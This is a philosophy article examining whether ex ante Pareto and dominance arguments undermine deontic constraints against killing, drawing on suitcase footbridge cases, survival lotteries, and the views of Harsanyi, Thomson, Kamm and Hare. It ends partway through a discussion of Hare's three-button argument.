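# Ex Ante Pareto and Dominance Arguments Against Moral Constraints Under Uncertainty

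## Constraints, prospects and the suitcase case

A deontic constraint is a rule against doing a kind of act, such as killing, even when doing it would prevent more acts or harms of that kind. Many people accept such a rule and think it wrong to kill one person to save several. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, reject it. Constraints face a particular difficulty when nobody yet knows who would be killed. Killing one member of a group to save the rest may then improve every member's chance of survival, including that of the person who is killed, so that following the constraint gives everyone worse prospects. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against constraints at all. Those who think it does disagree about whether constraints stop applying only in such cases or were never correct.

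Support for constraints comes largely from judgments about cases. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) discusses a puzzle from Philippa Foot about a surgeon with five dying patients. A healthy young man has organs that would save all five, but he declines to give them. Everybody to whom Thomson put the case thought that the surgeon may not operate. Yet she also thought that a bystander may throw a switch to turn a runaway trolley away from five workmen and onto one. Both agents would kill one and save five, so the rule cannot simply be that killing one is worse than letting five die. One difference is that the surgeon needs the young man, since the five would die if he vanished before the operation, while the bystander could still save the five if the lone workman vanished. Thomson found this test too simple as it stood, because on a track that loops back the bystander would need the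 workman's body to stop the trolley, and she thought that turning it was still permissible. The footbridge cases resemble the surgeon's because the agent can save the others only by using the one person's body.

### Two footbridge cases

Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, gives the simplest version of the problem, scaled down from a case by the philosopher Caspar Hare. In Opaque Footbridge, three people, A, B and C, are inside three suitcases. Someone has just reshuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is in which. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, which are on the track, and the third is on a footbridge above. You can push a lever that topples the third suitcase onto the track, where it will stop the trolley and save the other two people, but the person inside it will die.

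After the shuffle, A has a 1/3 chance of being on the footbridge and a 2/3 chance of being on the track. If you push, A dies only if A is on the footbridge, so A's chance of death is 1/3. If you do not push, A dies only if A is on the track, so the chance is 2/3. The same is true for B and C, so pushing halves each person's risk of death.

Footbridge cases more often have five people on the track, as in the one Adelstein (2024) discusses in a guest post on the philosopher Michael Huemer's blog. When all six people are in shuffled suitcases, each has a 1/6 chance of death if you push and a 5/6 chance if you do not. With *n* people, one of them on the footbridge, the chances are 1/*n* and (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the advantage of pushing grows with *n*.

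These sums treat every death as equally bad for the person who dies, which one could deny. Kowalczyk cites Thomas Nagel for the view that deliberate killing is no worse for the victim than accidental death, and notes that Thomson, in later work, disagreed. She thought it worse to die because someone grabs you off the street for your organs than to die of organ failure after a long illness. But this difference would matter here only if it were large. Let *a* be how bad an accidental death is for a person, and *k* how bad it is to die as the means of stopping the trolley. Each person's expected harm is then *k*/3 if the agent pushes and 2*a*/3 if the agent doesn't, so pushing is better for each of them as long as *k* is less than 2*a*. With six people the threshold rises to 5*a*. Hare also has a case in which being killed by the agent is the less bad way to die. As Harman (2015) describes it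 in a review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness*, the agent's victim would die quickly and painlessly, and the two people left unrescued would die slowly and in pain.

Transparent Footbridge is the same case except that everyone knows who is in which suitcase. Suppose A is on the footbridge. If you push, A will certainly die and B and C will certainly live; otherwise, B and C will certainly die and A will live. Pushing is now plainly against A's interest, and the belief in a constraint is strongest in this case.

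### Prospects and the Pareto principles

A prospect is the set of possible outcomes of an option for one person, each with its probability. In Opaque Footbridge, if you push, A's prospect is a 1/3 chance of death and a 2/3 chance of life. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that one should choose the option whose prospect is best for everyone, if there is one. ("Ex ante" means before the event.) Ex post Pareto is the principle that one should choose the option whose actual outcome is best for everyone, if there is one.

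In Opaque Footbridge, ex ante Pareto implies that you should push, since pushing gives A, B and C each a better prospect. Ex post Pareto does not imply this. Whichever way the shuffle turned out, one person will fare better if you refrain and two if you push, so neither option is better for everyone. In Transparent Footbridge, neither principle favors either option. No uncertainty remains, so each person's prospect is a single outcome and the two principles coincide.

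Ex ante Pareto is appealing largely because it seems that one should be able to justify an act to each person it affects. An option that gives every one of them a worse prospect is hard to defend to any of them. One apparent counterexample is a committed Jehovah's Witness who refuses a risky blood transfusion that would probably save his life. Giving it to him by force seems wrong, even though it affects nobody else and raises his chance of survival. Kowalczyk replies that loss of autonomy is itself a harm. If that loss is grave, the transfusion does not give the Witness a better prospect, so the principle does not require it. If the loss is slight, the principle does require the transfusion, and Kowalczyk thinks that is correct. This reply requires a broad account of what is good for a person, which raises a problem for the argument about Opaque Footbridge. If autonomy counts in this way,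 toppling a suitcase with an unconsulted person inside may also take something from people that their chances of survival don't reflect.

### Why have constraints at all

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) distinguishes two roles that rights might have in a moral theory. One could make it a goal to minimize violations of rights, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". On this view, one might have to punish a man one knows to be innocent to stop a mob from killing and burning its way through part of a town. Or one could treat rights as side constraints, which limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

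Nozick acknowledges that side constraints can look irrational, since if violations matter so much, it seems we should minimise them. His answer begins with sacrifices within a single life. A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. This reasoning does not extend to making some members of a society bear burdens so that others gain more, because there is no social entity that undergoes the sacrifice for its own good. There are only separate people, and the person whom others use "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

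If this is the reason for constraints, they exist to protect each person from an uncompensated sacrifice. Kowalczyk points out that Nozick's remarks then seem to suggest that the constraint does not apply in Opaque Footbridge. Given what anyone knows at the time, pushing is in everyone's interest and sacrifices nobody's interests for anybody else's.

Nozick might not have to agree. He also writes that people may not be sacrificed or used for other ends without their consent, and A, B and C have not consented. He thinks the argument from separate persons, by itself, prohibits only sacrificing one person to benefit another. Prohibiting force used for a person's own benefit requires the further idea that each individual has his or her own life to lead. Opaque Footbridge has features of both cases. Each of the three gets a better chance of living, which makes the act look like forcible help.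 But one of them dies so that the other two can live, and gets nothing afterwards that could make up for it. How to classify the act depends largely on whether having had a better chance of living compensates the person who dies.

### Three meanings of "dominated"

Calling refusal to push in Opaque Footbridge a dominated choice combines several claims, and not all of them are true. A dominated choice is, roughly, one that is worse than the alternative whatever happens. The table shows what happens to each person in each state, meaning each way the shuffle could have turned out. Each state has probability 1/3.

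| Person | A is on the footbridge | B is on the footbridge | C is on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Push: dies. Refuse: lives. | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. |
| B | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. | Push: dies. Refuse: lives. | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. |
| C | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. | Push: lives. Refuse: dies. | Push: dies. Refuse: lives. |

Each row gives one person's prospect. In every row there is one death if you push and two if you refuse. Pushing therefore stochastically dominates refusing for each person, meaning that it gives them at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of well-being, and a higher chance of reaching some level. With only life and death at stake, this is simply a higher chance of life, which one can prefer without a theory of risk. Kowalczyk relies on a version of what the decision theorist Michael Resnik called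 the better-chance principle, on which one should choose between two gambles with the same two prizes by taking the one with the higher chance of the better prize. If death as a means is even slightly worse than accidental death, strict stochastic dominance fails, because refusing then guarantees that a person avoids the worst outcome. Pushing may still give everyone the better prospect, but one has to show this by weighing the harms, as in the comparison of *k* with 2*a* above.

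Each column counts deaths across the group. In every state, one person dies if you push and two die if you refuse. This makes refusing worse overall only if it does not matter which people die. The comparison also does not depend on ignorance, since Transparent Footbridge is a single column of the table, with the same two deaths against one. Anyone who accepts a constraint there already accepts that it can be wrong to do what leaves fewer people dead, so they are unlikely to be moved by the fact that pushing does so in all three columns. The opaque case adds the comparison along the rows.

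Decision theorists usually use "dominance" in a stricter sense, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Pushing does not dominate refusing in this sense for any of the three. When A is on the footbridge, A lives if you refuse and dies if you push, and the same is true of B and C in their own states, as the diagonal of the table shows. So although refusing gives A a worse prospect, it is better for A if A is on the footbridge, and you know before you act that it will be better for somebody.

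A defender of constraints can build on that, as Harman does in discussing a case of Hare's with the same odds, where the person within the agent's reach is stuck inside a gorilla suit and could be any of three people. If we call whoever is in the suit "Sam", then, as Harman points out, killing Sam does not give Sam a 2/3 chance of survival. The appeal to everyone's prospects leaves open whether one can justify the killing to Sam. Against this, A, B and C can each say that they do not know whether they are Sam and that, given what they know, they would rather you pushed. Both points are true, and the disagreement is about which of them bears on what you may do.

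The remaining sense of "dominated" applies to a series of choices. A course of action is dominated in this sense if, in every state, it leaves someone worse off than another available course would and no one better off. Kowalczyk uses sequential Pareto, the principle that one may not follow such a course, in his case against constraints that lapse under ignorance. The principle does not apply to a refusal in Opaque Footbridge, where there is only one choice and refusing saves whoever is on the bridge. To use it against someone who accepts a constraint, one must show that following the constraint through several decisions leads to a loss of this kind. That objection would be harder to answer than the head count, because the constraint's defender could not point to anyone whom the course of action had spared.

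### The positions

Kowalczyk sorts the main views by what they imply in the two cases.

| Position | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex ante deontology | Push | Do not push |
| Ex post deontology | Do not push | Do not push |

Permissivism is the view that there are no deontic constraints. It is broader than consequentialism, since a permissivist can hold that people are often free to do less than the best, for instance by keeping money that would do more good elsewhere. Ex ante deontology is the view that constraints give way when the act improves everyone's prospect. It combines constraints with ex ante Pareto, and Kowalczyk considers it the most attractive of the compromises, though he argues against it. Ex post deontology is the view that constraints hold even when breaking them improves everyone's prospect. It is the only one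 of the three views that conflicts with ex ante Pareto in Opaque Footbridge. Hare (2016) argues against it in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, claiming that one should do what is expectedly best for everybody.

Some views fall outside the table because they leave the agent a choice in one of the cases. On Kowalczyk's account, Hare thinks that you should push in the opaque case but may push or refrain in the transparent one. Setiya (2020) argues in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* that ignorance of who will die matters to the ethics of killing, but less than ex ante deontologists suppose. On this view, you must not push when you know who is on the footbridge, but you may push or refrain when you do not know.

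## Survival lotteries and Thomson's appeal to everyone's advantage, 1953–2008

Decades before philosophers wrote about suitcases, economists asked which distribution of incomes a person would choose without knowing which income they would receive. John Harsanyi turned this question into a theory of ethics. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe how he used the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to build a measure of social welfare in two papers, from 1953 and 1955. In that theory, if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, the person ranks the gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

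### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi (1953) sketched the earlier argument in a few lines in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. It uses an impartial observer who knows what each position in a society is like but not which one he or she will occupy, and who gives each the same chance. With *n* people, whose utilities under some arrangement are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the observer's expected utility is the average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. A self-interested observer therefore ranks societies by average utility. In Transparent Footbridge, an observer with a 1/3 chance of being each person would want you to push.

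Harsanyi's 1955 argument, which uses no imaginary observer, assumes that each person's preferences among prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, as do the preferences we form on behalf of society. It also assumes that society should be indifferent between two prospects if everyone is. This last condition is closely related to ex ante Pareto because it applies to prospects and not just to final outcomes. Harsanyi showed that, under these assumptions, social value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, possibly plus a constant.

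To see why, take two prospects and a third that yields one or the other on the toss of a fair coin. Each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two prospects, and the social value of the toss is halfway between the social values of the two prospects. The Pareto condition means that social value depends only on the list of individual utilities. So the rule that turns these lists into social values must take midpoints to midpoints, and must also preserve the weights in mixtures at any other odds. The only rules that do this are weighted sums of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

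If we add that each person's life counts equally, two lives outweigh one, and pushing has the higher social value in both footbridge cases. Someone who accepts ex ante Pareto because of Opaque Footbridge may therefore find that it commits them to more than they wanted to accept. A defender of constraints can reject the second assumption, because a constraint limits what an agent may do, and there is no obvious reason for it to affect a ranking of prospects from society's standpoint.

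It is also unclear how far the two arguments support utilitarianism. In *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) compared the appeal to expected utility, the appeal to an equal chance of every position, and a third defence of Harsanyi's. They found that, given complete information about welfare, each ranks social alternatives differently and none gives the classical utilitarian ranking. The differences matter less when the only outcomes are life and death and everyone has the same odds.

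The standard objection to the observer is that a choice made in ignorance does not bind people who know their positions. Harsanyi's observer could be an outside judge, or a person with an equal chance of ending up in each position. *To be or not to be involved* examines this distinction with a questionnaire. But A, who knows they are on the footbridge, is neither kind of observer and never agreed to anything. Even if A would have agreed before learning the facts, it is hard to see why that should matter now. Yesterday I might have accepted a bet that I would now be certain to lose, but if nobody offered it to me, I don't owe anyone the stake.

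This objection has much less force in Opaque Footbridge, because A, B and C really are ignorant, as are you, so nobody has to imagine away what they know. The question remains whether such ignorance can justify killing someone. Philosophers first debated this at length when discussing organ transplants.

### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying. Y needs a heart and Z needs lungs. No organs are available, but killing one healthy person, A, would save both. Y and Z agree that it is wrong to kill the innocent, but they point out that they are innocent too. They ask why they should be the ones to die just because they had the bad luck to fall ill.

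Y and Z propose giving everyone a number. Whenever two or more dying patients could be saved by transplants and natural deaths have not supplied the organs, a central computer would pick a suitable donor at random. Doctors would then kill the donor and use the organs. Y and Z do not want doctors to grab passers-by, because that would be arbitrary and would give doctors a terrifying power. They would exclude people who brought their illness on themselves, since it would be unjust to kill people who live moderately to save a heavy smoker or drinker. Harris thinks such a scheme might save so many lives that everyone would have a better chance of reaching old age.

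Harris gives no figures, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 100 suffer organ failure each year, purely by chance. Half need a heart and half need lungs. Without the lottery, all 100 die, and each resident's risk at the start of the year is 1 in 1,000. With the lottery, 50 donors die and all 100 patients live, so the risk falls to 1 in 2,000. More generally, if the risk of organ failure is *p* and each donor saves *m* patients, the lottery reduces the risk of death from *p* to *p*/*m*.

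To the objection that people would live in terror of being called, Harris replies that the chance of being called could be lower than the risk of dying on the roads, which terrifies few people. He takes an objection from self-defence more seriously. If I may kill A to save Y and Z, others may kill me to save P and Q, and many people will not accept that anyone should have to give up his life this way. But Harris finds it paradoxical to appeal to self-defence against a scheme that makes everyone more likely to survive, and Y and Z can claim a right of self-defence too.

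Harris (1978) reports another objection, J. G. Hanink's suggestion that Y and Z cannot have A killed without intentionally seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs. Harris had already answered on their behalf in 1975 that they only want A's organs, and would be delighted if artificial ones would do. This answer is not very convincing, because by the same reasoning someone who cuts out a stranger's heart to sell it does not intend to kill.

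One alternative is to draw donors only from among the dying, who seem to have nothing to lose, for instance by giving a dying patient X's heart to Y. Harris objects that this treats the sick as a class whose lives matter less. Once a general lottery exists, Y and Z are no longer going to die anyway, so their hopeless condition can't justify singling them out. The starting point therefore matters a great deal, since the lottery looks like insurance before anyone falls ill, but takes A's life to save Y and Z once they are sick and A is healthy.

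### What the lottery does to people's habits

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, largely accepts Harris's view of killing and letting die. He suggests making the lottery voluntary to answer those who think it would violate people's rights. People could join a mutual benefit society whose members alone share the risks and benefits. Since one donor might save four or five others, it would seem imprudent not to join.

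He objects that the lottery removes a reason to look after one's health. At present, a person who overeats bears the risk of heart disease. Under the lottery, that person could get a new heart from someone healthier, and overeating would not raise his chance of being drawn. It might even lower that chance, because the computer would presumably pass over people whose organs were too damaged to be of much use to others, leaving careful people to supply organs to careless ones.

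Harris excluded people with self-inflicted illnesses to prevent this, but Singer doubts that anyone could apply the exclusion. Smoking and drinking affect several organs, and researchers had also linked sugar, eggs and meat to disease. Driving, exercise and occupation affect a person's risk too, since coal mining is more dangerous than teaching philosophy. The scheme would have to either let the imprudent benefit at the expense of the prudent or regulate almost every part of members' lives. Singer imagines that such regulation would lead to illicit cake shops that provide revenue for the Mafia. He concludes that the scheme fails on utilitarian grounds.

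In the town above, the lottery kills one person for every two patients, so the loss of incentives would raise yearly deaths above the original 100 only if it more than doubled the number of patients. If each donor saved four people, the number would have to more than quadruple. Singer gives no evidence of effects that large. But even if nobody changes their habits, a careful resident whose own risk of organ failure is below 1 in 2,000 loses by joining the two-patient scheme. The lottery is then not to everyone's advantage, so ex ante Pareto does not support it.

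Neither point helps someone who objects to the killing itself. Singer's argument would fail if illness struck entirely at random, and it does not apply to the suitcases, where nobody can affect the shuffle.

A military version comes closer to that condition. Kowalczyk cites an account, in Jonathan Glover's *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), of a survival lottery proposed for Allied bombers in the Second World War. As the story is usually told, planes that did not need fuel for the return journey could carry more bombs, so fewer would have to fly. Sending some crews, chosen by lot, on one-way missions would leave more airmen alive than sending everyone on ordinary ones. If all the crews face similar dangers, the plan improves each airman's chances before the draw, and no healthy group can expect to be made worse off for the sake of the sick. Yet an airman who drew a one-way mission might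 find little comfort in his earlier good odds.

### Thomson's early morning

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, bases a theory on those earlier odds. She is still trying to explain why the bystander, whom she now calls Bloggs, may turn the trolley although the surgeon may not operate. In her 1985 article she had suggested that the surgeon, unlike the bystander, violates other rights of the victim besides the right not to be killed. She abandons this explanation in the book because people also have a claim that others not hit them with trolleys.

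Thomson's new solution begins with how the six people came to be on the tracks. Suppose that five thrillseekers climbed a fence to sit on a track in use and bet on whether the driver could stop in time. The trolley company had assured the one person on the other track, a gardener, that no trolleys run there. She thinks that Bloggs must not turn the trolley in this case. But he may turn it if all six are workmen and the company assigned their positions for the day by lot.

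Early in the morning, before the company has drawn lots, a workman who will be among the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving if Bloggs will turn the trolley, and only a 1/6 chance if he will not. At noon the men know their positions, and those working alone have reason to hope that Bloggs will do nothing. At three o'clock the trolley is heading for the five, and turning it means certain death for the man on the other track. Thomson holds that Bloggs may still turn it, because early in the morning it was to the advantage of all the workmen, including that man, that Bloggs would turn it later.

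The argument depends on the lottery. If the company had a special class of "Beam Fitters" who always worked alone, a policy of turning trolleys onto lone workmen would lower the Beam Fitters' chances of survival and raise everyone else's. There would then be no time at which the policy was good for everyone.

Thomson denies that she is relying on what the workmen would have agreed to. If she were, she would be exposed to the objection to Harsanyi's observer. Nobody asked the workmen, and she thinks hypothetical consent makes no moral difference. A man might consent to having his throat slit because he has the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin, but this would not make it permissible. If David is unconscious under a fallen tree and will die unless a doctor amputates his leg, the doctor may operate even if David, shaken awake, would be too confused to agree. The doctor may do so because the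 operation is good for David, taking into account any deeply held beliefs that would make it bad for him.

When success is uncertain, Thomson defines the size of an act's advantage to a person as the increase in the probability of a good result multiplied by how good that result would be for the person. An operation can be to a patient's advantage, and therefore permissible, even if the patient then dies. Thomson acknowledges that the trolley case is different. The operation is to the patient's advantage when the doctor acts, but turning the trolley is no longer to the lone workman's advantage at three o'clock. She does not say that he has lost his claim not to be killed, which remains as stringent as it would be if the other track were empty.

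Thomson explains why the permission lasts by comparing two statements. "Smith may shout 'Boo'" can be true when Smith is alone in the woods and false when he is in church. "Smith may shout 'Boo' even when in church" does not become false when he walks into a church. She claims that the permission in the morning was of the second kind. It was to everyone's advantage that Bloggs turn the trolley later even though, by then, one workman would be worse off for it. By three o'clock, the only change is that we know who he is, and the permission already allowed for that.

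The reasoning is valid if there was such a permission, but someone who accepts a constraint will dispute that there was. They can grant that a policy of turning trolleys was good for each workman in the morning and still doubt that it made a later killing permissible regardless of what the victim then wanted. It is also odd to say that the man on the track has already had his share of the benefit. As Thomson notes, the workmen get the better chance only if Bloggs will in fact turn the trolley. If he was never going to, the lone workman's odds were no better than they would have been without Bloggs, so he has had no earlier benefit that would require Bloggs to turn the trolley on him now.

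### Why the surgeon still may not operate

In discussing transplants, Thomson takes up Singer's worry about incentives but gives it a different role. She asks whether there is any time at which it would be to everyone's advantage that the surgeon kill a healthy person when five need organs. Healthy adults know that they are healthy, and many know that they take care of themselves. The policy lowers their chances of survival and raises those of the sick, so they are like the Beam Fitters. It may also encourage others to be careless, increasing the demand for organs. Since it is enough for her verdict that some people lose, Thomson doesn't have to show that the lottery would cause more deaths than it prevented.

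Thomson then imagines a world where nothing anyone does affects their health and organ failure strikes without warning. The surgeon's policy would now raise everyone's chance of survival. But she thinks people might still reasonably object because of how they would die, since a long illness leaves time to bring one's affairs to some meaningful conclusion, while being seized for one's organs does not. The policy would be to their advantage only if they also had no concern for the future beyond wanting to survive and did not mind the use of their bodies. In that case, she accepts that the surgeon could proceed.

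This shows how few survival lotteries the principle would allow in practice. But the principle also permits some killings that most defenders of constraints reject. Suppose that each morning a lottery sends one of six workmen to paint a footbridge and the other five to the track below. In the afternoon everyone can see who is on the bridge, as in Transparent Footbridge. Pushing him would stop a trolley, and in the morning it was to all six men's advantage that a bystander do so. Thomson could not easily appeal to a worse way of dying, because a trolley would kill him just as it would kill the man on the side track. Her principle seems to allow the push, even though the same act would be wrong if he had always painted the bridges.

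Thomson does not say that Bloggs must turn the trolley. He may do nothing if he believes such things should be left to chance or feels unable to kill anyone. He may also flip a coin, but fairness does not require it, because the company has already held a fair lottery and a coin flip would reduce each man's chance of survival, as of that morning, from 5/6 to 1/2. Her principle is therefore weaker than ex ante Pareto, which requires acts rather than merely permitting them, but it is broader in one respect. Ex ante Pareto depends on people's prospects when the agent acts, whereas under Thomson's principle their prospects earlier in the day, or even in the distant past, can justify an act that is now plainly bad for one of them.

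### Kamm's objection and Thomson's retreat

Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints, denies that an advantage to everyone makes such a killing permissible. Kowalczyk cites her *Morality, Mortality* (1996) as an example of ex post deontology. Her opposition fits the account of constraints in her 1992 essay on the significance of status. For Kamm, people's inviolability depends on what others may permissibly do to them, not on how likely they are to be harmed or killed. If we may kill one person whenever that improves everyone's odds, more people might survive, but it would be permissible to kill any of them, including the survivors, for that purpose.

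On this account, Thomson has looked for the wrong kind of thing. The workman's status was never just a means of staying alive, so a better chance of survival cannot compensate him for losing it. The account also explains why it should not matter whether the victim's odds were good in the morning. But the reply Harris has Y and Z make applies here too. When someone objects that the lottery fails to respect A's individuality, they ask why A's individuality is more worthy of respect than theirs. A workman who would rather have the better odds can similarly ask why he should value a status that makes him more likely to die. Kamm can answer that people have this status whether or not they would choose it, but then she is no longer defending constraints as something each person has reason to want.

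Thomson eventually gave up the judgment that her principle was supposed to explain. According to Shaver's *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), by the time of "Turning the Trolley" (2008) she despaired of finding a difference between turning the trolley onto one person and pushing one person into its path. She concluded that none was needed, because the bystander may not turn the trolley either.

Thomson gives the bystander a third option. Besides doing nothing or turning the trolley onto the one workman, he can turn it onto himself. Giving up his own life would be admirable, but morality does not require it. If he is unwilling, Thomson thinks, he may not make the workman give up his instead. In a passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) reproduces, she compares him to someone who wants to send money to Oxfam and could afford to, but does not feel like using his own and steals it from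 another person. The bystander's conduct is worse, since he takes a life. Simkulet (2023), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, asks how the bystander could force on the workman a sacrifice he was unwilling to make himself.

The harder step is from this case to the original one, in which the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. According to a summary of the article from Oxford University Press, Thomson infers that if turning the trolley onto the workman is unacceptable with three options, it should be unacceptable with two. One could reply that the bystander wrongs the workman only because he has another way to save the five. The Oxfam comparison counts against that reply, because a person with no money still may not steal from others to give to charity. But most people think stealing is permissible when it is the only way to save several lives, so the comparison does not settle what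 the bystander may do.

Thomson's new view also brought her back to Philippa Foot's solution, as *Thomson's Trolley Problem* notes while arguing that she was mistaken. Foot held that killing one is worse than letting five die. A driver may steer toward one workman because he will otherwise kill five, but a surgeon may not kill one person to save five patients, because he would otherwise only let them die. In 1985 Thomson had used the bystander as a counterexample, since he too would only let five die if he did nothing, yet she thought he could turn the trolley. Once she decided that he may not turn it, the case no longer counted against Foot.

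None of this shows that an earlier lottery makes no difference. Even if the workman has no duty to give his life to strangers, he might have less ground for complaint than someone who was always going to be on that track, because he and the strangers shared in a draw that was good for each of them. But anyone who uses this idea has to explain why odds the workman no longer faces should count against him. An argument about the suitcases can avoid this problem, because A, B and C are still in ignorance when you must decide whether to push.

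## Hare's argument for doing what is expectedly best for everyone, 2013–2016

Thomson's principle had to rely on odds that the victim no longer faced. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead argues from cases in which everyone is still ignorant when the agent acts. His book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013) starts from what someone who cares about other people would prefer. His 2016 article divides the killing into smaller acts, each of which affects only one person and improves that person's chances.

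### Caring about each person

The gorilla-suit case is a variation on a simpler one, which Harman (2015) describes in her review of the book. You are alone on a boat when you rescue Amy from an island. You then learn that Brian and Celia are in trouble on another island, far away. You have enough fuel to reach them only if you knock Amy on the head and burn her body.

A familiar complaint against constraints is that they make agents care about avoiding wrongdoing themselves instead of caring about people. A defender can answer that someone who refuses to kill Amy is caring about Amy. This answer isn't available in the gorilla suit case, because you don't know which of the three is on your boat. If you care about Amy, you will want her to have a 1/3 chance of an early death rather than a 2/3 chance, so concern for her favors killing the person in the suit, as does concern for Brian and for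 Celia. On Harman's account, Hare concludes that anyone who still prefers not to kill must simply want not to be a killer.

That conclusion is hasty. A postal worker may refuse to open a sealed letter out of concern for the writer's rights, rather than her own purity, even if she doesn't know who wrote it. Similarly, you might refuse to kill because whoever is in the suit has a right not to be killed. Hare could reply that the worker's refusal begins to look pointless if everyone who might have written the letter would be better off with it open.

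The case rests on a general principle that Hare calls Prospectism, which is that you should prefer the option with the better prospects. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates it with a rescue. If you row left, you will save somebody in three hours, and if you row right, you will save somebody else in two and a half. You don't know who is where, and each person is equally likely to be on either side. Rowing right gives everyone the same chance of rescue as rowing left, but the rescue would come sooner, so according to Prospectism you should prefer to row right. Your choice is then the same as it would be if either direction saved the same person, only sooner if you row right.

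The reviewer thinks this could become an objection. In one case two people's interests conflict, although you don't know whose they are, and in the other there is no conflict. It may seem obvious that this difference must sometimes matter, and if it does, Prospectism is false. According to the reviewer, Hare does not consider this objection in the book. The objection is serious for the suitcase case. In the matching case without conflict, only A is in danger, and you can cut A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. Hardly anyone would object to doing that. The 2016 article can be read as an attempt to argue from the acceptability of reducing A's risk to the acceptability of the killing.

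### From one person to a group

In the abstract of that article, Hare criticizes several theories on which you should sometimes not do what is "expectedly best for everybody", meaning what gives each person the best probability-weighted average result. He claims that it is fine to act in an individual's expected interests when dealing with that individual, and that many such dealings may make up a dealing with a group.

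1. If an act affects exactly one person, and gives that person a better prospect than not doing it, you should do it.
2. There is a set of acts, one for each member of the group, such that each act affects only that member and improves that member's prospect, whichever of the other acts you do.
3. So you should do each of these acts, whichever of the others you do.
4. If you should do each of several acts, whichever of the others you do, you should do them all.
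5. So you should do them all.
6. Doing them all leaves everyone with the same prospect as a single act that affects the whole group, and what you should do is the same in both cases.
7. So you should do the single act.

For the first step, Hare relies on a principle he calls defeasible privacy. Kowalczyk describes it as similar to one-person ex ante Pareto, the principle that if a choice affects exactly one person, you should choose the option whose prospect is best for that person. "Defeasible" presumably means that other considerations, perhaps a promise or the person's own refusal, can override the principle.

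If the first premise is only that each act is "fine", meaning permissible, the argument can establish at most that doing all of them is permissible. This would still refute ex post deontology, which forbids pushing in Opaque Footbridge, but it wouldn't show that you have to push. Kowalczyk reports the stronger version, on which you "should" do each act and therefore all of them.

The other theories Hare criticizes help show where one could resist his argument. Suppose three people will each have 4 units of well-being unless you choose a gamble that gives 7 to two of them and nothing to the third, with each equally likely to get nothing. The gamble raises everyone's expected well-being to 14/3, or about 4.7. An ex post egalitarian, who cares about how equal the final outcome is, may refuse it because it is certain to produce inequality. But this egalitarian has no objection to offering the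 same odds to someone who lives alone, since that person has nobody to be unequal to. The egalitarian can accept the first premise and deny the fourth, arguing that inequality is a relation between people and appears only when you put the gambles together.

A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, can object earlier in the argument by rejecting the first premise. If the extra weight is large enough, avoiding a 1/3 chance of nothing matters more than raising the average, even when only one person is affected.

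Defenders of constraints look more like the egalitarian. They usually don't object to a doctor risking a patient's life to give that patient a better chance of living. They object to killing one person for the sake of others, so this objection applies only when more than one person is involved.

### The three buttons

To apply the argument to the suitcases, Hare needs a way to carry out the push one person at a time. Kowalczyk adapts Hare's device for three people. Two parallel tracks each have a trolley heading for two suitcases and a footbridge that holds a third. A, B and C are in the suitcases around the first track, and someone has just shuffled the suitcases. The suitcases around the second track contain sand. Button *a* moves A to the corresponding position around the second track, so if A was on the first footbridge, A will be on the second. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and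 C. You can't see where anyone goes. If you move anybody, the suitcase on the second footbridge topples onto the track and stops the second trolley, whether it contains a person or sand.

If you leave A at the first track, there is a 2/3 chance that A is in one of the two suitcases in front of the trolley and dies. If you move A to the second track, A dies only if A is on the footbridge, which has a probability of 1/3. Pressing *a* therefore halves A's risk of death, and it doesn't affect B or C, whichever other buttons you press. Buttons *b* and *c* work the same way for B and C, so the second premise is true. If you press all three, one person falls from the footbridge and dies and the other two live, just as if you had pushed the lever in Opaque Footbridge.

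The table gives the number of deaths for each way the shuffle could have turned out.

| Buttons pressed | A in a footbridge position | B in a footbridge position | C in a footbridge position | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *a* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 |
| *a* and *b* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each press lowers the average by 1/3, which is the improvement in one person's chance of living. The first press could also make things worse. If A was safe on the first footbridge, pressing *a* alone kills A and still leaves B and C to die. A surgeon takes the same risk when an operation might kill a patient who would have recovered without it.

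### Whether pressing the buttons uses anyone

Many defenders of constraints object above all to using one person to save others, and no single press seems to do that. Suppose you press only *a*. If A was in front of the first trolley, sand stops the second one and A lives. If A was on the footbridge, A falls and stops a trolley that was only going to hit sand, so you have killed A but A's death has saved nobody.

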